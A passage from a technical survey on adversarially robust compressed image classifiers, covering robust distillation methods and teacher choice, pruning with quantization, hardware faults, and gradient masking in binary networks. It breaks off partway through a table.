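Goldblum and colleagues' method, ARD, runs PGD against the student, then trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's output on the clean image. The subscript $\tau$ marks probabilities at temperature $\tau$, which they set to 30 on CIFAR-10. They usually set $\alpha = 1$, so the true label is used only in the attack. The teacher needs one forward pass per image, so ARD took the same time as adversarial training. Both took 41 hours for a MobileNetV2 on one GPU, compared with five hours for distillation on clean images.

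Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, introduced RSLAD, which replaces the true label with the teacher's probabilities everywhere. Its attack pushes the student's output as far as possible from the teacher's output on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ARD for the same 300 epochs scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. RSLAD's attack with ARD's loss gave 50.35%, ARD's attack with RSLAD's loss gave 49.94%, and full RSLAD gave 51.49%.

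The probabilities used to train the student have to come from a robust network. When Zi and colleagues trained the student on the probabilities of an ordinarily trained WideResNet, its best AutoAttack accuracy was 42.87%, lower than the 47.88% it reached with label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability to the wrong classes for every image.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, started from a different worry. A teacher trains on adversarial examples made against itself, so it may do badly on those made against the student. Their method, IAD, therefore weights the teacher's label by

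$$w = T_y(x')^{\beta},$$

where $T_y(x')$ is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the student's adversarial example and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$ and a teacher probability of 0.9, the teacher's label has a weight of 0.9. If the probability is 0.2, most of the weight goes to the student's own output on the clean image. The attack itself involves only the student.

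AdaAD, which Bo Huang and colleagues published in 2023, uses the teacher in the attack. It searches for the perturbation that makes the two networks' outputs differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image. Goldblum and colleagues had tried using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the label in ARD, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. That label may work better in AdaAD because the attack also uses it to choose the image.

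The drawback of AdaAD is that each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the teacher as well as the student. With a WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, a step takes roughly 13 times as many operations as attacking a ResNet-18 alone, and about 70 times as many as attacking a MobileNetV2 alone.

### Small students under AutoAttack

The next table compares CIFAR-10 experiments by Zi's team with those by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who retrained the earlier methods themselves for *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. Both teams used a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, which had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack in Zi's experiments and 54.33% in Li's. The two rows without a teacher are the baselines.

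| Method | ResNet-18 (Zi and colleagues) | ResNet-18 (Li and colleagues) | MobileNetV2 (Zi and colleagues) | MobileNetV2 (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 83.38/45.83 | 82.50/48.04 | 82.48/46.32 | 79.99/45.11 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 81.93/49.23 | 82.78/47.63 | 80.57/47.17 | 80.98/46.51 |
| ARD | 83.93/49.19 | 83.29/50.01 | 83.20/48.34 | 81.80/48.67 |
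| IAD | 83.24/49.10 | 82.84/50.10 | 81.91/48.40 | 81.44/48.06 |
| RSLAD | 83.38/51.49 | 82.98/51.49 | 83.40/50.17 | 83.11/50.28 |
| AdaAD | not tested | 84.28/52.02 | not tested | 83.86/49.95 |

RSLAD beat the better of the two baselines by 2.3 to 3.8 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was at least as high in every column. The gain was larger for MobileNetV2 than for ResNet-18 in both sets of experiments. ARD and IAD gained less, and Zi's ResNet-18 students trained with them were no more robust than those trained with TRADES. AdaAD was about half a point better than RSLAD on ResNet-18 and slightly worse on MobileNetV2, so its extra computation helped little here. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that RSLAD raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 24.68% with adversarial training to 28.00%.

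Better training without a teacher closes part of the gap. Li and colleagues also tested squeeze training, which trains a network on perturbations that lower the loss as well as on harmful ones. With it, a ResNet-18 reached 50.01%, the same as with ARD, and a MobileNetV2 reached 47.12%. RSLAD still did better, by 1.5 and 3.2 points respectively. Their own method, CGARD, also gives the student labels from a perturbed image on which the teacher is at least as confident as on the clean one. It beat the best earlier method by 0.4 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is close to the sampling error.

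ARD's early gains were larger partly because the baseline was weak. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% under 10-step PGD by early stopping a ResNet-18, without a teacher. ARD also needs a good enough teacher. *DARD* used a ResNet-56 as the teacher, a deep but narrow network that normally has far fewer weights than a ResNet-18. ARD was then a percentage point more robust than adversarial training under PGD but almost a point less robust under AutoAttack (45.78% against 46.63%).

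A MobileNetV2 has about as many weights as a ResNet-18 pruned to 80% sparsity. The best such ResNet-18 so far, pruned using HARP with S2AP, scored 50.10% under AutoAttack, about the same as a MobileNetV2 trained with RSLAD. The comparison is rough because the recipes differ, but the MobileNetV2 runs on ordinary hardware without wasting operations on zeros.

### When a stronger teacher gives a worse student

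Zi and colleagues distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's up to a WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that a very large teacher is too complex for the student to learn from. But they trained the four smaller teachers themselves and took the two largest from another team, so the training recipe changed along with the size.

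In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) tested the idea by distilling each of 15 RobustBench teachers into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including the four above. The table lists seven of the teachers in order of their own robustness. A ResNet-18 that Lee and Chung trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46% under AutoAttack.

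| Teacher | Weights (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack (mean of six methods) | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71 | 43.17 | 20% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 71.59 | 46.51 | 38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20 | 50.20 | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38 | 42.05 | 15% |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained differently | 36 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 65% |
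| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94 | 51.87 | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54 | 45.37 | 37% |

The strongest teacher gave a student three points worse than TRADES, while a teacher 17 points weaker gave the best student. Teacher size does not explain this. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of weights, but their students differ by 6.5 points. A teacher with the student's architecture also did worse than one with 24 times as many weights.

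The last column is Lee and Chung's explanation. It gives the share of training images on which an attack made against the student also affects the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher. An attack transfers if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S),\, T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S),\, T(x+\delta_T)\big),$$

so that the teacher's output under the student's attack is closer to its output under its own attack than to its clean output. Suppose that there are two classes and that the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers it to 0.6, the two sides are 0.31 and 0.02, and the attack transfers. If it lowers the probability only to 0.85, they are 0.01 and 0.27, and it doesn't.

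Across all 15 teachers, the student's mean robustness has a rank correlation of 0.98 with this share and −0.35 with the teacher's own robustness. However, the share comes from students already trained with RSLAD, so it may partly be a result of the failure. A student that has memorized its training images probably has weaknesses of its own, and attacks that exploit them would not transfer. With the WideResNet-94-16 as the teacher, changing only the distillation method raised the share from 20% to 33%. So the share depends on more than the teacher, and nobody can measure it before training a student.

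Lee and Chung also found that a strong but ineffective teacher puts nearly all the probability on the correct class for the student's adversarial examples, and that its student then overfits. The WideResNet-94-16's student lost 5.4 points of robust accuracy after its peak, and the better WideResNet-28-10's student lost 7.0, compared with 0.2 for the students of the two most effective teachers they examined closely. To test whether this confidence causes the overfitting, they mixed the true labels into the outputs of the effective WideResNet-70-16. The more weight the true labels had, the more the student overfitted and the more its outputs depended on which images it had trained on.

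Their remedy, SAAD, multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$w_i = -\sum_c T_c(x_i')\,\log T_c(x_i').$$

The entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class, and 2.30 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten. With the WideResNet-94-16 as the teacher, a ResNet-18 student trained with SAAD reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for the best of the six older methods and 46.46% for TRADES. The weighting may not account for the whole gain, because SAAD also averages the student's weights from epoch 95 onwards, which reduces overfitting by itself.

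Choosing a more effective teacher helped more than using SAAD. Plain RSLAD with the WideResNet-34-10 from the table scored 52.21%, about two points more than SAAD with the far stronger teacher. With a similarly effective WideResNet-34-20 teacher, SAAD scored 52.69% and AdaAD 52.43%, a negligible difference.

### Images the student cannot learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the overfitting to particular training images. For each network design, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods, and attacked the training images at each network's best epoch. They call an image unlearnable for that design if the attack succeeded against all 60 networks. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

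A large teacher can therefore be right, and confident, about images that the student can't classify robustly. To see why this does harm, consider two classes. Let $t$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $p$ the student's probability on the attacked image. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit is

$$p - t .$$

A student that finds nothing useful in the image has $p = 0.5$. If the teacher gives $t = 0.99$, the derivative is −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 from the true label. Training keeps pushing the student towards the correct class, which it can then reach only by memorizing random details of that image. If the teacher gives $t = 0.5$, the derivative is zero and training doesn't push the student either way.

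Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a simplified model. Each image consists of several patches, one with a signal and the others with random noise. The student is a two-layer network that cannot respond to the signal in the unlearnable images. It learns the signal it can use regardless of the teacher. With a confident teacher, it also memorizes the noise in at least one unlearnable image, just as it does in adversarial training with true labels. An attacker can exploit the memorized pattern on new images, where the student's robust error is close to one half or higher. With a teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable images, the robust error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the student can't use some signals. It also needs far more input dimensions than training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image and 50,000 training images. The result supports the mechanism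 but can't be used to predict the size of the effect in a real network.

Experiments on real images give better evidence. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the ResNet-18 overfitted more with adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but hardly at all with an uncertain one. They also trained a ResNet-18 adversarially after giving the unlearnable images random labels. It fitted almost all of the random labels, and its robust test accuracy followed nearly the same course as with the correct labels. Giving random labels to the same number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to add little to the student's robustness on new images.

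The next table compares two teachers. The confident one is a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and an average entropy of 0.06 on the unlearnable images. The uncertain one is a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% accuracy and an entropy of 1.88. The student is a ResNet-18, and the table gives its clean and AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | Student of the confident teacher | Student of the uncertain teacher |
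|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26/40.07 | 85.26/49.62 |
| IAD | 84.41/40.49 | 84.83/48.66 |
| RSLAD | 84.37/38.40 | 84.44/49.86 |
| AdaAD | 84.10/40.51 | 85.69/52.08 |

The choice of teacher changed robust accuracy by 8 to 12 points, compared with 2 to 3.5 for the choice of method. Clean accuracy barely changed, so it can't be used to identify a bad teacher. IAD did not help, although it was designed to handle unreliable teachers. It relies on the teacher most when the teacher is confident in the correct class, which is when the label is harmful on an unlearnable image.

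Early stopping would remove about half of the damage. Averaged over these four methods and a fifth, the confident teacher's student finished 12.5 points behind the other student under 20-step PGD. It had fallen 7.2 points from its peak, while the other had fallen 0.5, so their peaks were about 5.8 points apart. A good teacher therefore raises the student's peak as well as preventing the later fall.

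The choice of teacher matters mainly at large attack budgets. Across four teachers, the robust accuracy of the best and worst students differed by 13.6 points at 8/255 but by only 2.0 at 2/255. The number of unlearnable images for ResNet-18 also fell with the budget, from 5,217 at 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

### Choosing a teacher

Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, Lee and Chung found a correlation above 0.9 between the student's final robust accuracy and the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors of the student's robust accuracy. Finding the unlearnable images with 60 networks would take far too much compute, but using a single adversarially trained network to find them reproduced the correlation. Together with the other results, this suggests the following procedure.

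1. **Train the student's design without a teacher.** Use adversarial training or TRADES and keep the best epoch on held-out images. This network is also the baseline that distillation has to beat.
2. **Find the difficult images.** Attack the training images with ten-step PGD against this network and keep the perturbed images that it misclassifies.
3. **List the candidate teachers.** Include only networks that are clearly more robust than the baseline under AutoAttack. A network that outputs equal probabilities for everything has the highest possible entropy and would be a useless teacher.
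4. **Rank them by entropy.** Run each candidate on the perturbed images from step 2 and average the entropy of its outputs. This takes one forward pass per image. On CIFAR-10, two teachers with entropies of 1.91 and 1.58 gave good students, and two with 0.87 and 0.20 gave poor ones. These values don't carry over to datasets with more classes, where the maximum entropy is higher.
5. **Distil from the best two or three.** RSLAD is a good default, and AdaAD is worth trying if the teacher is small enough to run in every attack step. Use early stopping, and drop a teacher if the student's robust accuracy falls sharply after the first cut in the learning rate.
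6. **Compare with the baseline under AutoAttack.** Train both networks for the same number of epochs, and repeat the comparison with a second random seed if the gain is below about two points.

If the only available teacher is confident, SAAD is the best-supported option. If there is no robust teacher, the baseline from step 1 can teach a new network with the same architecture. Lee and Chung found that a ResNet-18 teacher reduced overfitting in a student of the same architecture when taken from its best epoch, but worsened it when taken from its last epoch.

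The evidence for the entropy ranking comes mostly from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student, and the same team did both studies. Lee and Chung also found thousands of unlearnable images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but this doesn't show that entropy ranks teachers equally well there. Distilling from one low-entropy teacher as well is a useful check of the ranking on a new dataset.

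## Combining pruning, quantization and fine-tuning

An engineer can prune a network and quantize the remaining weights, before or after adversarial training. The combined compression ratio is smaller than the product of the two separate ratios, because the device also has to store the position of each remaining weight.

### What a size budget buys

A ResNet-18 has 11.17 million weights, which take 44.7 megabytes at 32 bits each. Removing 99% of them leaves about 111,700 weights, which take 0.11 megabytes at eight bits each, a 400-fold reduction counting only the weight values. If each remaining weight also needs a 16-bit position, it takes three bytes instead of one, so the network needs 0.34 megabytes and is 133 times smaller than the original.

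At 90% sparsity, storing the position of each remaining weight in 16 bits would take 2.23 megabytes, twice as much as the 8-bit weights. A bit map takes 1.40 megabytes at any sparsity. It has one bit for every weight in the original network, set to one if that weight remains. The weights and map together take 2.51 megabytes, which makes the network 18 times smaller than the original, compared with 40 times if only the weights are counted. The map is smaller than 16-bit positions whenever more than one weight in 16 remains.

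| Sparsity | Bits per weight | Weights (MB) | Positions (MB) | Times smaller | Times smaller without positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 11.17 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 32 | 4.47 | 1.40 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 18 | 40 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.56 | 1.40 | 23 | 80 |
| 99% | 32 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 67 | 100 |
| 99% | 8 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 133 | 400 |
| 99% | 4 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 160 | 800 |

Better encodings of the positions can save only a limited amount of space. If the remaining weights are scattered at random, their positions take on average at least 0.47 bits per original weight at 90% sparsity and 0.08 bits at 99%. With 8-bit weights, the network can therefore be at most 25 times smaller at 90% sparsity and 199 times smaller at 99%.

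Lower precision also saves less space in a sparse network. Going from eight bits to four halves the size of a dense network but shrinks the 99% sparse one by only 17%. The normalization layers also add to the size of the sparse network, because after training they need one scale and one shift for each of the roughly 4,800 channels. At 32 bits, these add 0.04 megabytes in total and reduce the compression factor from 133 to 120.

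Filter pruning doesn't require recording the positions of the remaining weights, so removing half the filters from every layer and storing the rest in eight bits makes the network about 16 times smaller. This is nearly as much compression as 90% unstructured sparsity gives.

### Rounding a pruned network to eight bits

Sehwag and colleagues rounded two VGG16 networks to 8 bits, one dense and one they had pruned to 99% sparsity by learning importance scores. Clean and robust accuracy each fell by less than half a percentage point, even in the pruned network. They describe this as another fourfold compression, but if the position of each remaining weight is stored in 16 bits, the saving is only twofold, from six bytes per weight to three.

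They measured robustness with two attacks. One reused adversarial examples made on the 32-bit version of the network, and the other was the gradient-free Square Attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network and test | 12 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, clean images | 82.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| Dense, transferred examples | 60.8 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Dense, Square Attack | 64.1 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
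| 99% sparse, clean images | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| 99% sparse, transferred examples | 49.4 | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| 99% sparse, Square Attack | 52.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |

The clean results are convincing, and the pruned network was no more sensitive to rounding than the dense one. The robust results are much weaker evidence. The pruned network scored 41.7% under PGD before rounding, so the transferred examples were a considerably weaker attack than PGD. Accuracy under Square Attack rose by 13 points between 12 bits and 6, although clean accuracy fell. The rounding probably hides small changes in the network's output that the attack needs to guide its search.

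Sehwag and colleagues did not test the pruned and quantized network with PGD because quantization makes the gradients discontinuous. The straight-through estimator gets around this problem, so the network can be attacked directly. Other tests of dense robust networks found that eight-bit quantization caused almost no loss of accuracy under PGD, so a large undetected loss is unlikely here.

### ATMC: one problem with two limits

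Pruning first and rounding later means that the choice of weights takes no account of the rounding. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, instead put pruning, quantization and factorization into a single adversarial training problem. They call the method ATMC, for adversarially trained model compression. It writes the weight matrix of each layer as

$$W = UV + C,$$

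where all three matrices are sparse. With $U$ and $V$ at zero, this is ordinary pruning. With $C$ at zero, it is a factorization, which can describe a large matrix with few numbers. If $U$ has a single nonzero column and $V$ a single nonzero row, 1,024 numbers are enough to fill a 512 × 512 matrix with 262,144 nonzero entries. The matrix $C$ then corrects individual entries.

The method minimizes the loss under attack subject to two limits:

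$$\sum_l \|U_l\|_0 + \|V_l\|_0 + \|C_l\|_0 \le k, \qquad \text{at most } 2^b \text{ different nonzero values in each matrix.}$$

The engineer chooses only $k$ and $b$ for the whole network. Training chooses the values themselves, so they need not be evenly spaced.

It is hard to find the nearest weights that satisfy both the sparsity limit and the limit on values, but each limit is easy to satisfy separately. Gui and colleagues therefore used ADMM, as Ye and colleagues did for pruning. The weights satisfy the sparsity limit, and a copy of them satisfies the limit on values. For each batch, the program does the following.

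1. **Attack.** It perturbs the images with PGD.
2. **Train and prune.** It takes a gradient step that lowers the loss and pulls the weights towards the copy. It then keeps the $k$ largest entries across all layers and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Round the copy.** It adds the running total of past differences to the weights and sorts the entries of each matrix into $2^b$ clusters, plus a fixed cluster at zero. Each entry takes the mean of its cluster. With $b=1$, the entries 0.02, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.9 could become 0, 0.55, 0.55 and −0.9.
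4. **Update the total.** It adds the new difference between the weights and the copy.

The team tested ATMC on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on the three colour datasets. The CIFAR networks were ResNet-34s, which take 85 megabytes uncompressed. At 32 bits, ATMC gave better combinations of size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy than pruning or factorizing a robust network and then fine-tuning it. It also beat adversarial training with only a sparsity limit, especially at the smallest sizes, where Gui and colleagues attribute the advantage to factorization. The 8-bit networks were about a quarter the size of the 32-bit ones at the same sparsity and remained competitive.

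These sizes include the nonzero weights and the list of allowed values, but not the positions of the nonzero weights. If each position took 16 bits, using 8-bit weights would again make the network about two times smaller. The main tests used the same seven-step PGD attack as the training, and a longer attack would probably have found more adversarial examples. ATMC at 32 bits kept its lead over pruning and fine-tuning when the team changed the perturbation budget to 2/255 or 8/255, or used two other attacks.

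In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) give exact figures comparing ATMC with their own method for a ResNet-38 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Their method adds output layers partway through the network and stops computing once one of them is confident enough.

| Network | Clean/robust accuracy | Million multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarial training | 83.62/42.29 | 79.4 |
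| ATMC | 83.81/43.02 | 56.8 |
| Early exits | 83.79/43.32 | 57.8 |

ATMC cut multiplications by 28% with no measurable loss of accuracy. That reduction is too mild to show how ATMC performs at the very small sizes where its factorization should help most. Early exits save about as much computation but no storage, because the device still needs the whole network for difficult images.

Later work on factorized networks has looked for alternatives to adversarial examples. In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) penalize ill-conditioned factors and report over 94% compression with adversarial accuracy at or above that of their uncompressed baselines.

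### Compressing first and fine-tuning against attacks

Thorsteinsson and colleagues reversed the usual order to save training time. They trained a network on clean images, compressed it, and then trained it adversarially for only three epochs. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes and three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning took about 14. They estimate that fine-tuning a compressed network takes about 10 minutes.

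These times exclude the ordinary training that comes first. If each adversarial update takes 21 forward and backward passes (20 for the attack and one for the weights), 20 epochs of ordinary training would add about six minutes. The time saved is still large, and anyone who already has an ordinary network can skip this step.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 given full adversarial training without compression reached 85.77% clean accuracy and 57.93% accuracy under 20-step PGD. When a normally trained ResNet-18 was compressed and then adversarially fine-tuned, it reached 82.62% and 56.56% with 50% filter pruning, and 84.21% and 60.03% with 8-bit quantization. Pruning the adversarially trained network and fine-tuning it adversarially gave 83.55% and 57.27%, hardly better than starting from the normally trained one.

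Most of this gain comes from the fine-tuning rather than compression. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning an uncompressed ordinary network raised its robust accuracy from 4.26% to 77.53%. The pruned version reached 76.74%, the 8-bit version 79.43%, and a factorized version with 50% compression 75.40%. Full adversarial training reached 82.51%.

For their larger networks, the team used only the two PGD variants in AutoAttack. The next table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 for a WideResNet-50. The last two columns show networks that started from ordinary training.

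| Dataset | Full adversarial training, dense | 8-bit, then fine-tuned | 80% pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.37/92.24 | 99.10/92.43 | 98.88/91.82 |
| SVHN | 89.51/38.37 | 90.87/38.76 | 88.29/35.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.24/15.89 | 65.15/17.09 | 50.41/15.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.78/2.00 | 33.78/2.78 | 23.16/4.98 |

The compressed networks match full adversarial training, but that training was poor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Dense ResNet-18s in the benchmark of Piras and colleagues scored between 43.5% and 49.5% on CIFAR-10 under all four attacks, about three times the score of the much larger network tested here. Thorsteinsson and colleagues trained for 20 epochs without momentum, which is too little, and they acknowledge that their CIFAR-100 training was suboptimal. Their summary table also lists 75.92/19.99 for the fully trained CIFAR-10 network, so the baseline is uncertain.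 The MNIST test is easy because its perturbation budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the usual one for that dataset.

Two comparisons by other teams favour starting from a robust network. Hu and colleagues pruned a ResNet-38 with an ordinary method and then trained it against ten-step PGD. It was more than two points less robust than their early-exit network, which used about the same computation. Li and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet-20s were about ten points more robust when adversarial training started from robust rather than ordinary weights.

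Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning are therefore a reasonable way to repair a compressed network that has no robustness. If a robust version of the network is available, or there is enough compute to train one properly, compressing that version is better.

### Do the losses add up?

In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) tested how quantization, pruning and clustering, separately and together, affect the robustness of networks for very small devices such as microcontrollers. Clustering makes groups of weights share a single value, much like the rounding step in ATMC. The adversarial examples for both training and testing came from FGSM and PGD.

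The reductions generally lowered robustness, but combining them was no worse than applying them individually. Some techniques could even improve resistance to small perturbations. Combining reductions may add little further loss because a single step causes most of it. If pruning loses four points and 8-bit rounding loses none, the combination also loses about four. Sehwag and colleagues' clean accuracies fit this pattern, since going from 12 bits to 6 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in the dense VGG16 and by only 0.6 in the 99% sparse one.

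This probably won't hold at very low precision. Two-bit adversarial training failed even on a dense ResNet-20, and pruning would leave the network less capacity to fit the attacked images. When combining methods, it helps to add them one at a time and attack the network after each step to see which ones reduce robustness.

### Faulty hardware

Some chips store weights in memory cells that can fail permanently. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated such faults by zeroing random weights, and robust networks degraded more than ordinary ones. One might therefore expect pruned robust networks to be especially fragile, because each remaining weight should matter more and the faults hit only those weights.

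The experiment did not confirm this. The table gives the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks and their accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 91.17 ± 0.92 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 98.35 ± 0.12 | 92.25 ± 1.52 | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 71.07 ± 10.55 |
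| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 91.26 ± 1.27 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 98.39 ± 0.18 | 92.32 ± 1.27 | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 78.95 ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 89.59 ± 1.28 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

Moderately pruned networks did best, but with five runs and such large standard deviations, the differences could be due to chance. At 80% faults, every network's accuracy fell to between 11% and 13%, close to chance level.

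A dense network with 80% random faults scored 11.80% on clean images, while a network with 80% of its weights pruned scored 98.33%, although both keep a fifth of their weights. Pruning removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest, whereas the faults affect random weights after training has finished.

Dangarikar and Merkel simulated only faults that set a weight to zero, in networks with full-precision weights. Compressed storage creates other risks. In an 8-bit weight, an error in the highest bit changes the value by half the range of the grid. An error in the bit map is worse, because the device reads one value too many or too few and every later weight in that layer is misplaced. A standard error-correcting code adds eight bits to every 64. Protecting the positions this way would add about 0.03 megabytes for a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity.

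## Checking that measured robustness is real

A compressed network may keep its accuracy under attack because it is robust, or because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Gradient masking is a common cause of such failures, and some kinds of compression produce it as a side effect.

### How compression masks gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference that were claimed to be robust without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

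The team sorted the causes into three groups. A step function or a numerical error can make the gradient wrong or nonexistent. Randomness, such as a randomly chosen precision, can change the gradient from one step to the next. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink toward zero or become extremely large.

Rounding is a step function, so the exact gradient of a network with rounded activations is zero for every pixel, and PGD never moves the image from its starting point. Adversarial examples may still exist just past the next step. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same situation in networks that classify by looking up binary patterns in memory. Small changes within certain regions don't affect the output, but changes that leave a region may.

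The attacker can get around this with the straight-through estimator, which engineers already use to train rounded networks. Athalye and colleagues run the real step function in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth function only in the backward pass. The resulting gradients are approximate. For example, with two-bit activations, the estimated gradient implies that raising an activation from 0.35 to 0.36 raises the rounded value by 0.01, but the value stays at 1/3 until the activation reaches 0.5, then jumps to 2/3. Single steps can therefore go the wrong way, but the errors tend to average out over many steps, so the attack needs more steps than usual. Using the smooth function in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Attacking only the full-precision copy is therefore not an adequate test of the rounded network.

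Binary networks have a further problem. Their weights are +1 or −1, which is large for a neural network, and their logits are large as a result. Galloway and colleagues measured logits about four times as large as in a full-precision network. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \beta \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x f_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, $y_k$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others, and $\beta$ is a constant that multiplies all the logits. Suppose that an image has logits 4, 2 and 1, and that the first class is correct. The table shows what happens as $\beta$ changes.

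| $\beta$ | Logits | Probability of the correct class, $p$ | $1-p$ | $\beta(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 16, 8, 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 40, 20, 10 | 0.999999998 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 60 | 240, 120, 60 | almost exactly 1 | $8 \times 10^{-53}$ | $5 \times 10^{-51}$ |

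The predicted class is the same in every row, so the same adversarial examples exist. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$. With $\beta = 60$, the gradient rounds to zero and the pixels don't move. With $\beta = 10$, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so the attack still pushes the wrong logits up but no longer pushes the correct one down.

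### Binary networks before and after rescaling

The first study of binary networks under attack contained signs of masking. Galloway and colleagues trained MNIST networks on clean images and tested them with the single-step attack FGSM at a budget of 0.3. They attacked each network directly and with examples made on a small substitute network trained to imitate it. The table gives accuracy for networks with 256 filters in the first layer.

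| Network | Direct attack | Attack made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one who has to imitate it. Against the plain binary network, the attacker with full access did worse, so the network's measured robustness of 78% came largely from gradient masking. Adding a small scaling factor inside the network removed both the masking and the apparent robustness.

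In one study, a network with randomly sampled weights in one layer kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of a strong iterative attack and 38% after 1,000 steps. The same attack reduced nearly all the study's full-precision networks to zero accuracy. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binary networks, calls the robustness from this randomness fake.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed how serious the problem is on CIFAR-10. They trained binary networks on clean images and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They fixed the problem by multiplying the logits by a suitable $\beta$ before computing the loss. This scaling never changes the predicted class, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network.

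| Network | Binary part | Clean accuracy | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
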